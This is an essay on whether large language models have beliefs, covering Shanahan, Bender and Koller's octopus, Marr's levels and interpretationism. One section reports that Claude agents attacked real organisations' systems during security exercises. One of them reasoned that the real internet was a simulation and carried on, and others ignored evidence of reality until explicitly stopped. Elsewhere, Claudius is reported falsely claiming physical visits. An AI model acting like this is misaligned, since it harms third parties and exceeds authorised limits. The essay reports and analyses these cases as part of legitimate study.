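Readers of the original paper could understandably miss this, because the animals in brackets appear only in the note. In the paper, Shanahan writes that *humans* are the natural home of talk about beliefs, and that our expectations of one another rest on a mutual understanding that comes from our common evolutionary heritage. Adding a camera or wheels to a machine would not give it that heritage, and Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, lacks it too. If belief required it, the argument would come close to the species claim. Shanahan calls its absence only "an important consideration" when we decide how to speak, but a reader could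 easily think the heritage is a requirement for belief.

The note mainly responded to a different misreading, that the paper claims a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs. Shanahan rejects that view and regrets having written sentences that suggest it, including one about tasks that can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, where "cast as" would have been better. More generally, Shanahan distrusts philosophical claims that X is, or is not, Y, and prefers to ask how we should use words. "LLMs do not literally have beliefs" is therefore shorthand for saying that it is not always appropriate to call what an LLM says its "belief", even when it would be if a person had said the same thing.

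Calling a description "not appropriate" could mean that it is misleading or that it is false. A teacher who says that some of the class passed, when all of them did, has said something true but misleading. If calling BOT's state a belief is inappropriate only in this way, BOT may have beliefs, and an ascriptionist can agree with everything Shanahan says. Shanahan's wording in the published paper suggests this reading, since he writes that the word would *imply* a kind of answerability to the world that BOT lacks. But if the description is false, Shanahan does take a view about which systems have beliefs.

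Shanahan would probably refuse to choose between a question about belief and a question about the word "belief", on the ground that there is no further fact about belief beyond the proper use of the word. That position is respectable, but it does not resolve his disagreement with other philosophers. Both sides still have to say which features of a system make the word fit, and they can argue about those features whether they think they are studying belief itself or the word.

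### From the bare model to the robot

Shanahan himself describes the features through a series of systems. With each addition, we need fewer reservations about using the word "belief". The last column of the table applies the series to the example of the pot.

| System | What it can do | Can it find out whether the pot is full? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare model | Return probabilities for the next token | No |
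| Simple chatbot | Hold a conversation | Only by asking someone |
| Chatbot with image input | Also respond to pictures | If someone sends it a picture |
| System with tools | Also fetch web pages or run code | If the information is online |
| Robot, or avatar in a virtual world | Also move around and look | Yes, if the pot is in its own world |

If a model that accepts images describes a picture as showing a dog, its words may depend on something that often accompanies dogs, such as a kennel. Shanahan says that such a system's words are merely correlated with its pictures, whereas our words are causally connected to the world. But people also sometimes mistake an empty kennel for a sign of a dog, and we can test whether a system relies on the kennel by showing it a dog without a kennel or a kennel without a dog. The worry is therefore about how well a given system works, and Shanahan agrees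 that this will vary between systems.

A system that consults outside sources can look for evidence and "change its mind". In the published paper, Shanahan says that the word "belief" is then "a little less misleading", a remark that is not in the preprint. But he maintains that when Alice checks Wikipedia, more happens than an update to a model of word sequences in her head, because she is an animal who shares a world with other speakers.

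The paper's example of a robot is SayCan, a system from 2022 that carries out household tasks such as cleaning up a spill. An LLM scores possible actions, like finding a sponge, for how useful they would be. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to score how feasible each action is, since there may be no sponge within reach. The robot then takes the action with the best combined score. Shanahan was not very impressed, because SayCan used language for little more than taking instructions and naming its own actions, and its LLM had learned language from text alone.

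The paper concludes that we should be "just as cautious" about robots of this kind as about systems without a body. This is hard to reconcile with the later note, which says that caution becomes less necessary at each step. The most natural solution is to treat the series as a list of relevant abilities and judge each system by how much of each it has. The word may then fit a clumsy robot with twenty phrases less well than a good research assistant that runs only on a computer. The order of the steps also matters less than the image of a ladder suggests, because the paper discusses outside sources before images, the note reverses them, and a system can have either without the other.

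### Where the agents of 2026 fall

BOT is no longer a typical chatbot. ChatGPT, for instance, has web access, so it can look up Burundi and correct itself. The argument about simple chatbots therefore does not apply to it without changes. Any judgment about whether ChatGPT has beliefs has to start from the table's rows for images and tools.

Robots have come very close to the scene with the pot. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that does high-level reasoning for robots. Spot, a robot made by Boston Dynamics, visits instruments around an industrial site and photographs them. Some are sight glasses, small windows that show the level of a liquid. The model estimates how full the glass is, allowing for the camera's angle. In tests of reading instruments, it succeeded 93% of the time when it could zoom in and run code to measure proportions, compared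 with 23% for its predecessor.

Its successor also talks with people and processes continuous video. In Hansen and Xu (2026), *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Spot fetches a bag of popcorn when someone asks for it in ordinary language. The model can track a task's progress and retry failed steps. Its accuracy was 91.3% at identifying when something happened in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup, but only 57.4% at judging which of five stages a task had reached.

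These robots go and look, and what they find affects what they do next. That answers part of the complaint about SayCan. But if such a model acquired most of its language from stored data before it ever controlled a robot, it still did not learn to speak as a child does, so part of the complaint may remain. At an Oxford event in October 2024, the philosopher Anita Avramides pressed Shanahan to say more about what taking part in our world would require. Storrs-Fox reports in *How To Think About Large Language Models* that Avramides also warned against "selling our words cheap" to systems that are merely good enough. We shouldn't lower the standard for "belief" just because machines have become impressive. But the series gives only a direction, with no end point, and unless someone states the standard, people can raise it every time a machine meets it.

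Many other agents work entirely on computers. Suppose that a programmer asks one whether the tests for a piece of software pass. It runs them, finds that two fail, changes the code, runs them again and reports back. The agent has no body and could not find the pot, but it has done with the software what a person does with the pot. The software is also part of the world that the agent shares with the programmer. Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that an intelligent system needs grounding, which a body provides, but that it can have grounding without a body. They use the example of an LLM agent in a digital environment. If the same is true of belief, the step from tools to robots matters less than Shanahan's series suggests, at least for beliefs about software.

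Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ascribe beliefs to the Smallville characters, but mention that under psychofunctionalism the characters might not have them. Psychofunctionalists define belief by the role it plays in a scientific theory of human cognition, and the inner workings of these agents are very unlike ours. Because psychofunctionalism takes the human mind as its standard, it is closer to Vogt's traditionalism than anything in Shanahan's series is.

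The series leaves out one reason for hesitation. Storrs-Fox reports that, at the Oxford event, Shanahan also said that chatbots do not stand by what they affirm as steadily as human believers do, and that he preferred to describe them as playing the roles of characters who have beliefs. Adding a camera or a web browser does not by itself make a system steadier, since a robot could read a sight glass correctly and contradict itself a minute later.

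### "Disregarding evidence"

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), from the leading AI company Anthropic, shows how hard it has become to describe such agents without the language of belief. It concerns four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error they did. In each run, a single model acted through tools for between about 10 and 34 hours without a person taking part.

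In July, the company wrote that Claude apparently attacked real targets because it *believed* they were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on the basis of what Claude said. Instead, it wrote that Claude "tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence" that it was on the real internet.

The new wording avoids the word "believed" but presupposes at least as much. Only something that ought to respond to evidence can disregard it. A stopped clock that shows midnight at sunrise, for example, is not disregarding evidence. Saying that Claude disregarded evidence treats it as answerable to how things are, which Shanahan says BOT cannot be.

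For these agents, that much seems justified. They acted on real computers, received the results and chose their next steps accordingly. One of them, an internal research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, concluded that it was a replica and carried on. Much later it came across the name of a real company, declared that company outside the exercise and stopped. This is much like looking at the pot and finding it empty. But a person who finds a pot empty usually stops trying to pour from it, whereas when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

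With Claude Opus 4.7, ascribing a particular belief is more helpful. This model wrote that its target was a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise. Further signs that the company was real did not change its behaviour. It mostly held back when a notice said that access was not permitted, and stopped completely when explicitly prohibited. We can predict which information would change its behaviour if we say it believed that it had permission, but we would have predicted wrongly if we had said it believed that the company was fictional.

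Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results it had received, one at a time, they judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described only about 1% that way. Stronger signs of reality made it more likely to say that its surroundings might be real, but did not significantly change what it did. It mostly stopped only when told unambiguously that it was dealing with the live internet.

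What the model wrote was therefore only loosely connected to its evidence and its actions, and we rely in large part on those connections when we say that a person believes something. "Disregarded" suggests that the model had registered the truth and ignored it, while "misinterpreted" suggests that it had not registered it. The company found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Until that is clearer, it is safer to say that Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation than to say that it believed this.

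## Whether predicting text rules out having beliefs

There might seem to be a shorter way of dealing with Mythos 5. Whatever it wrote about simulations, it was only predicting text, and something that only predicts text does not believe anything. In general form, the argument is:

1. An LLM only models the statistics of text.
2. Whatever only models the statistics of text has no beliefs.
3. So an LLM has no beliefs.

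If this is sound, nobody needs to study how a particular model behaves or what is inside it.

The best-known critics of language models have defended something close to the view that predicting text rules out having beliefs, though they write about meaning rather than belief. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between those forms and what people use them to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) supplied the slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, where they describe a language model as stitching together linguistic forms according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". In *Science in the age of large language models*,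 Birhane and colleagues (2023) argue that LLMs, as sequence predictors, lack the "communicatively embodied and relational functionings" that making scientific meaning requires. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, doubt that there is a complete thing called "a natural language" for a model to capture.

Even if a language model doesn't understand text, it takes a further step to conclude that it has no beliefs. Vogt's hunting cat understands no English, and few people would deny it beliefs for that reason alone. But a text-only model only takes in and produces text. If the sentence "Burundi is south of Rwanda" means nothing to it, it is hard to see what else in the model could be the belief that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

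### What an LLM "only" does

The word "only" could apply to the task developers set the network, to its output, or to what goes on inside it.

In pretraining, the task is prediction and nothing else. For each token in the training text, a program computes the penalty

−log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

The penalty is zero if the network gave the token that came next a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty. This rule specifies what the program rewards, but not how the network makes its predictions. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, give the example of a model completing "The capital city of the Netherlands is". Nobody trains models to divide sentences into phrases, but they learn to do it because grouping "of the Netherlands" with "the capital city" helps to predict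 "Amsterdam". Similarly, natural selection rewards only reproduction, but it has produced animals that can see.

Bender and Koller accept that models learn a good deal of grammar by predicting text. They deny that models learn meaning, because they think text alone does not contain the necessary information. Their objection is therefore to the training data, and would also apply to a system trained only on text for a more ambitious task than prediction.

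The network's output is also less limiting than it sounds. By the rules of probability, the probability of a whole document is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(token₁, …, tokenₙ) = P(token₁) × P(token₂ | token₁) × … × P(tokenₙ | token₁, …, tokenₙ₋₁).

Any source of text fits this formula, including Ana, whose emails also come out one word after another. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that if some test can tell a model's longer passages from real ones, the model's next-token predictions can be improved. Suppose a model writes detective stories and keeps naming a murderer whom the earlier clues rule out. A test for this mistake would distinguish its stories from published ones, so the model could predict published stories better by getting the murderer right. Good prediction therefore requires attention to more than the next word, though the theorem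 does not show how a model gets the murderer right.

Older language models, called n-gram models, counted how often each word followed the previous few. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post that separates seven claims people make with the word "parrot", argues that one of them is true of n-gram models and false of LLMs. An LLM cannot work from a table of counts, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Almost any long message a user types is new, so the network has to compute the continuation from something more general. The phrase "the statistics of text" could describe either a collection of tricks about wording or something more like knowledge of geography.

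### Prediction after reinforcement learning

Post-training makes even the word "predicts" questionable. Training on people's ratings may change little, as Shanahan thought, but rewards for correct answers change more.

Suppose that nine out of ten texts that work out 17 × 23 give the right answer, 391, and the tenth gives 381. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give 381 a probability of 10%. Developers then let the model write its own answers and reward it only when they are correct. It gets the most reward by writing 391 every time, and its probabilities then no longer match the texts. The model is also writing the answer itself, so there is no hidden next token to predict. It still gives every token a probability, but this is now its chance of writing that token, not an estimate of what somebody else wrote.

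When developers train a large language model further, they often penalise it for straying too far from its pretrained version, so it keeps much of what it learned from text. But after this training, it is no longer strictly true that the model only models the statistics of text. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that the training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than simply adding a filter on top. Lin adds that a model in a loop with tools uses its next-token probabilities to choose actions. GeneGPT, a model that can query genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin nevertheless denies that current systems have unified beliefs, but not on the grounds that they are predictors.

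Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, make a related argument about what an LLM is for. They argue that a thing gets a new function when people go on to develop it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds to make it a better one. WD-40's makers designed it to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues say the basic product has hardly changed and conclude that it is still only a water displacer.

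They apply this to LLMs twice. Although an LLM only does arithmetic, it is more than a "number cruncher" because pretraining adjusts the arithmetic to predict tokens. Likewise, it is more than a next-token predictor once developers have trained it to answer questions and give advice. On this view, a base model used to look up facts is like WD-40, and a chatbot is like Play-Doh.

This is a good argument against "just", but it does not show that LLMs have beliefs. A book of household tips has the function of giving advice, and its publisher may have revised it many times to improve the advice, but the book has no beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues do not claim that the argument establishes belief. They set aside whether LLMs are sensitive to meaning, and say that much of that dispute depends on whether patterns in the use of words can amount to meaning.

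Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that calling a model a "next-token predictor" explains too little. One model might be trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so this does not explain why the baseball model can answer who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but can't help with whisking an egg. They compare the mistake to the "gene's eye view" in biology, the attempt to explain evolution entirely by competition between genes. Genes also have to work together in a genome. A gene that spreads by making extra copies of itself can damage its genome, and biologists can't understand this by looking at genes alone. Similarly, they argue that LLMs assemble text token by token, but can do so only because the models have learned how tokens fit together in sentences and paragraphs.

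A sceptic can accept nearly all of this. The baseball model knows about baseball because its developers trained it on text about baseball, and this explains its knowledge by the statistics of text. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that LLMs are both next-token predictors and devices for mapping networks of tokens. Someone who says that LLMs only model text could reply that they meant just such a map of how tokens go together.

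### Marr's levels and Ana's brain

So suppose, for the sake of argument, that an LLM does only model the statistics of text. Why should it follow that it has no beliefs? One answer is that prediction already explains everything the model does, which leaves nothing for beliefs to explain. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls this the architectural redundancy argument and objects to it using a distinction from David Marr's *Vision* (1982). Marr, who studied how the brain processes what the eyes take in, held that we can describe almost any complex information-processing system at three levels. Shevlin uses our sense of temperature as an example:

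| Level | Sense of temperature | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computational: what the system does, and what for | Register whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold | Predict the next token |
| Algorithmic: the steps by which it does this | Compare the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells | Multiply matrices of numbers |
| Implementational: the physical parts that carry out the steps | Nerves in the skin, the spinal cord and the brain | Computer chips |

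These descriptions can all be true of the same system. Tracing the nerves, for example, does not rule out a process that compares firing rates. Marr did not include a psychological level, which would describe a person as feeling cold and wanting a coat, but Shevlin thinks such descriptions can add to our understanding of whole systems. Shevlin therefore argues that describing a model completely in terms of matrices or next-token prediction has "little to no bearing" on whether psychological descriptions also apply to it.

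The same argument fails when applied to Ana. Suppose neuroscientists record every cell in her brain and explain, cell by cell, why her legs carried her to your office. Someone then argues that her brain only passes electrical and chemical signals, that whatever only does this has no beliefs, and that Ana therefore does not believe you wrote the paper. Only eliminativists, who think that beliefs do not exist, would accept this. Ana's brain enables her to believe things by passing signals. A sceptic about LLMs needs to explain why predicting text could not likewise be a way of believing things, or part of one.

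The parallel removes a reason for denying that LLMs have beliefs, but it gives no reason to think they do. We were sure that Ana had beliefs before anyone recorded her brain cells, but we are still asking whether a language model has any. We can also describe a pocket calculator at all three of Marr's levels, and hardly anyone thinks it has beliefs.

Lower-level facts can also affect whether some psychological words apply. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, but they can still judge accurately whether one shape is a rotated version of another, a task that most people do by picturing the shapes. We say that they do the task without imagery, rather than with a different kind of imagery, because the word "imagery" covers how someone does the task as well as the result. Shevlin calls such concepts "deep" and thinks that belief and desire are "shallow" by comparison, so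 that very different mechanisms could realise them. Representationalists might disagree about belief, since they require a certain kind of inner state. But they would then have to show that an LLM lacks this state, and the fact that it predicts text does not show that.

Shevlin sees a more serious threat in explanations of how a model came to say what it does. In 2025 Anthropic had a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine in its offices. Claudius said it had visited an address in person and would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. People often write about what they are wearing, and a model trained on their writing can produce similar sentences without having a body. Likewise, a model's training may be enough to explain why it says "I believe" or "I feel tired".

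Language models are trained to predict text that people wrote. This is a strong reason to distrust what models write about themselves, but a weaker reason to deny that they have beliefs about the world, such as that Burundi is south of Rwanda. People who wrote "I feel tired" were describing themselves, so their words carry no information about a model that repeats them. But people who wrote that Burundi is south of Rwanda were describing Burundi, and a model that says the same because it learned from them has something in common with a person who learned it from an atlas. We can explain where that person got the belief, and nobody treats the explanation as a reason to deny that they have it.

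### Tracking the writing or what it is about

The sceptic's best reply is that describing an LLM as modelling the statistics of text specifies what its model is about, namely text. Describing Ana's brain cells as passing signals leaves open what the signals are about, so she could still have a belief about you. On this view, the LLM has picked up patterns in what believers wrote without tracking anything they wrote about. That competes directly with the claim that it has beliefs about Burundi, and appealing to Marr's levels does not make the two compatible.

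Language models clearly do sometimes get answers right by relying on superficial cues. Bender and Koller cite studies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of whether it could follow arguments. When researchers added negated versions of the questions, so that particular words no longer hinted at the right answer, its score fell to chance. Another group tested whether BERT could tell when one sentence follows from another. It relied heavily on whether the sentences shared words, and did significantly worse than chance on examples designed to make this shortcut fail. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other.

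But shortcuts sometimes give wrong predictions. Suppose a story says, "Tom moved the keys from the red bag to the blue bag and threw away the red bag. When he needed his keys, he opened the". A model that picks the bag mentioned last will predict "red". Keeping track of where the keys are helps a model predict the right bag reliably, however many bags and owners a story has. Training rewards whichever method predicts better, so learning to predict text can push a model beyond surface patterns. How far it does so will vary between models and between subjects.

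A sceptic can still argue that a base model might only track what different writers take to be true about the keys, Burundi and everything else, without taking any of it to be true itself. A historian of astronomy does something similar when completing a sentence from a medieval textbook by writing that the Sun goes round the Earth, knowing that the textbook's author believed this but not sharing the belief. This is a better argument than the parrot comparison because it allows that the model represents a great deal. It also fits the fact that pretraining rewards a model for reproducing a common error whenever people are likely to write it. It fits less well once developers reward the answer 391, however many people have written 381. But where post-training rewards only what people like to hear, the sceptic can say that the model is still only tracking people's views, which now include the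 raters'.

### Words and the world

Bender and Koller would say the problem is deeper, because a model trained only on text cannot represent keys or Burundi at all. They imagine a highly intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands, where two English speakers, A and B, message each other. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it does not know what sticks or bears are. Unlike Searle in the Chinese room, it has no rulebook and has to learn everything from the messages, but Bender and Koller think no number of messages would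 be enough.

Alvarado (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know*, traces the problem to the *distributional hypothesis*, the idea that we can infer what a word means from the words around it. The linguist Zellig Harris developed it in the 1950s. To apply it, a program might record the two words on either side of each word in a large body of text. In "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dogs", it would record "quick", "brown", "jumped" and "over" for "fox". From millions of such records it computes a list of numbers for each word, and words that appear near similar words get similar lists. In one such set of lists, the nearest words to "queen" include "princess", "lady" and "Elizabeth". The procedure doesn't connect the word "queen" with any actual queen. Alvarado argues that LLMs inherit this gap, so even the true sentences they produce are true by accident.

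It seems wrong to say that the model is right "by accident". A stopped clock is right by accident, because its hands would be in the same position whatever the time was. If Burundi had been north of Rwanda, geographers would have written that it was, and a model trained on their writing would probably have said so too, because its output depends on what they wrote, which depends on the facts. Alvarado also calls the model's true sentences cases of "unjustified true belief", which, taken literally, would mean conceding that the model has beliefs.

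Dependence on the world is not enough for belief. The rings of a tree depend on past rainfall, but the tree has no beliefs about the weather. To say that the model's word "Burundi" refers to Burundi, we need an account of reference. On Saul Kripke's influential account, a name refers to something because a chain of speakers leads back to the thing's naming. Someone who has only heard the name in conversation can therefore use it to talk about the same thing as everybody else, which would explain how Ana can have beliefs about a country she has never visited. Kripke also required each new speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they got it from. A model trained on the writing of people in the chain may not meet this requirement. If it has no intentions, it may only pass the name along, as a photocopier does. The disagreement about reference then becomes a disagreement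 about whether models intend anything, which the distributional hypothesis doesn't settle.

Bender and Koller set an even higher standard, counting someone as understanding an expression only if that person can work out what a speaker intends by it. They predicted that a system trained only on form would eventually respond in a way that showed it did not understand, because people keep saying new things. In 2019 they gave GPT-2 a plea for help from someone being chased by a bear and armed only with sticks. It answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots can give sensible advice about this situation, but that counts against the prediction only if they learned from form alone. Most have learned from more than form, so the argument does not apply to them.

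Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and accept that photographs or records of successful conversations could supply some of what text lacks. They imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, and argue that it could not learn what the programs mean, because the code alone doesn't show what they do when they run. Developers now supply this information by running the code a model writes and rewarding the model if the code gives the right results. Bender and Koller also allow that people can talk about things such as bank accounts and computer file systems, which are as accessible to an agent working on a computer as they are to us. None of this connects the word "coconut" with coconuts, but it means that a model could lack meaning in one area and have it in another.

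Bender and Koller resist some possible counterevidence, though. In 2020, researchers were developing translation systems that learned from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translations to compare. Bender and Koller admit that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. That may be true, but if every success can be taken to show that the task didn't require understanding, no performance could count against their argument. The argument then rests entirely on their definition of meaning, which someone with a different theory of belief need not accept.

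### The argument repaired

A sceptic can avoid these objections by saying what a model would have to lack, instead of inferring it from the fact that the model predicts text. For beliefs about Burundi, the argument would be:

1. Nothing has beliefs about Burundi unless something in it keeps track of facts about Burundi, and not only of how people write about Burundi.
2. Nothing in this model keeps track of facts about Burundi.
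3. So this model has no beliefs about Burundi.

This argument is valid, and many representationalists could accept its first premise, though an interpretationist might not if "something in it" means a separate inner item. The second premise is now a claim about one model and one topic. It could be true of a base model but false of the chatbot developers make from it, or true about Burundi but false about arithmetic. To support it, the sceptic has to show that the model's answers go wrong when the wording is misleading, as researchers did for BERT, or look inside the model and find nothing that tracks the facts.

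The repaired argument also makes it harder to show that LLMs have beliefs. If Ana says that Burundi is south of Rwanda, that is good evidence that she believes it. The same sentence from an LLM is weaker evidence, because the model learned from a vast amount of text by people who believed such things, and it may have learned only their phrasing. A correct answer to a question that nobody has answered in writing, such as which way to turn on an unusual route through both countries, would be better evidence, because familiar phrases would not be enough to produce it.

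## Ascribing beliefs because they predict behaviour

We usually judge what people believe from their behaviour, without looking inside them. If Ana comes to your office with a question about the second theorem in a paper, we conclude that she believes you wrote it. Interpretationists see no reason to treat a language model differently. They hold that anything engineers find in its weights can at most explain how it has the beliefs its behaviour shows.

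### What interpretationism requires

Dennett held that any system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini). Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman state the condition more exactly in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). On their definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well.

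The definition covers beliefs and desires together because neither predicts much alone. If Ana sees your door and turns back, she may still believe that you wrote the paper but want to avoid you. We could make any belief fit anything she does by inventing a new desire for each action, but we couldn't then use those desires to predict what she does next. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe the further conditions that rule out such explanations. The beliefs and desires must be coherent and fairly simple, and they must yield accurate predictions that people can work out.

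Dennett argued that a successful interpretation picks out a "real pattern", so beliefs ascribed in this way are not just convenient fictions. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) illustrates the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Some groups of cells, known as gliders, keep their shape while moving diagonally across the grid. We could predict the grid cell by cell, but it is much quicker to say that a glider is heading for the corner. For Dennett, a pattern is real if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing every element, and beliefs are patterns of this kind in behaviour.

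Keeling and Street contrast this with Wilson, the volleyball with a painted face that the castaway Chuck treats as a friend in *Cast Away*. Ascribing beliefs to Wilson does not help anyone predict where the ball will roll. If Chuck's brother joined him and the two separately predicted what Wilson would do next and explained why, we would have no reason to expect them to agree. But two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can make the request and see who was right. So interpretationism does not imply that something has beliefs whenever somebody feels that it does.

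Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs, because it does not require consciousness, sentience or intelligence. They turn to the view because of a puzzle about names. If an LLM is like a photocopier, its words can get their meaning from the people who first wrote them. But an LLM sometimes introduces a new name for a new thing, and no earlier writer's intentions can explain what that name refers to. An interpretationist can say that the LLM's own intentions explain it.

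### The evidence we have about one another

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on interpretationism or any other theory of what belief is. They argue that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, plans and intentions. The part of their argument that concerns belief is short:

1. ChatGPT answers our questions. If we ask what the capital of France is, it tells us that it is Paris.
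2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers to a variety of questions on a topic knows things about that topic.
3. Anything that knows things also believes them.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs.

Williams would reject the third step, since he thought a machine could know when a plane leaves without believing it. Cappelen and Dever think it is reasonable to take the second and third steps unless something counts against doing so, though they do not insist that the steps hold for every possible creature. They think we reason this way about people all the time. Teachers, for example, set exams because correct answers show what students know. Someone who accepts that Claude answered a question about the capital of Spain, but denies that it knows the answer, needs a reason to treat Claude differently from a student.

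A traditionalist can point out that we know students have brains like ours and learned to speak as we did, and that each of us knows from our own case that such creatures have beliefs. So behaviour is not quite our only evidence about other people. But we probably don't depend much on the other evidence. People ascribed beliefs to one another long before anyone knew what brains were for, and Rudolfo's colleagues did so without wondering what was inside him.

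Cappelen and Dever also defend the first step against the sceptic's charge that it assumes too much. They argue that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them, and would put our accuracy at well over 99%. We hardly ever suppose that a pavement has beliefs or that a neighbour has none. So when millions of people talk to chatbots at length and judge that the chatbots are telling them things, Cappelen and Dever count this as strong evidence that the judgement is correct. They deny that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, is a serious counterexample. In one transcript, a company vice-president took it for a person but wrote "this is ridiculous" after its fourth reply.

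This record of success is less impressive than it sounds, because until recently almost everything that could hold a conversation was human. Cappelen and Dever mention this problem in a footnote. Perhaps we recognise minds by recognising people, so we should not expect to be reliable about anything else. Developers have also trained chatbots on the signs we use to recognise minds, so chatbots may fool us even if our judgments were reliable before. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), a reply to Cappelen and Dever, accepts that people's judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions.

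However, the argument depends on more than how chatbots seem to us. We can check whether ChatGPT answers questions about France correctly, whereas a decoy merely looks like a bird. The sceptic therefore has to explain the correct answers without appealing to knowledge.

Cappelen and Dever can handle thought experiments better than interpretationists can. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation up to some length and looks up the next one. It would talk as well as a person, but hardly anyone thinks it would have beliefs. This is a problem for the view that something has beliefs because its behaviour fits an interpretation. Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour only as evidence of belief. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, he could be innocent, but it is still reasonable to suspect him. Similarly, the fact that we can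 imagine a machine that talks without believing anything is no reason to think that ChatGPT is such a machine.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Everyday conversation does not tell us how accurately we can predict a chatbot by ascribing beliefs to it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder measure this for nine language models. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three settings. Every case involves a yes-or-no fact that the model cannot be sure about:

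| Setting | What the model reads | What it has to judge | One decision it faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney disease | A patient's age, medical history and habits | Whether the patient has chronic kidney disease | Whether to recommend screening |
| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | The game so far, as one innocent player saw it | Whether a certain other player is a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
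| Social science experiments | What participants in two groups saw | Whether the average result is higher in the first group | Which condition to prioritise in a follow-up |

For each case, they gave the model 16 different prompts. In three, the model rates how likely the fact is, as a number, on a five-point scale or by choosing a range. In the other 13, it makes a decision. One of these is the plain decision in the table, and the other 12 add conditions. For example, one prompt instructs the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least one third. In another, missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. A third offers a bet that wins two points if the patient is sick and loses one point if not.

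These three prompts should all lead to the same decision. If the probability of disease is z, the bet wins 2z − (1 − z) = 3z − 1 points on average, which is positive only when z is above one third. Someone who believes the patient has a 60% chance of being sick and cares only about the average outcome will therefore screen the patient and accept the bet.

Smolin and Wilder ask whether a single hidden number, z, can account for all 16 outputs. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that the fact obtains, from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). For each decision, they assume that

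logit Pr(act | z) = c + b · logit(z),

where "act" means saying yes to the screening, vote or bet, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). The intercept c and the slope b belong to the particular decision and stay the same across cases. Since b has to be positive, a stronger belief always makes the model more likely to act.

Suppose that c is 1.39 and b is 2. The right-hand side is then zero when logit(z) is −0.695, or when z is one third. This is the decision threshold, where the model is equally likely to act or not. For a patient with z = 0.6, logit(z) is about 0.405 and the right-hand side is about 2.2, so the chance that the model recommends screening is about 90%. With z = 0.2, the chance falls to about 20%. With a larger slope b, the chance would change more sharply around the threshold.

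One number can encode any behaviour if the formula for decoding it is complicated enough, so a good fit with a very flexible formula would show nothing. Smolin and Wilder therefore allow only a simple formula of the kind one would expect if z were a degree of belief.

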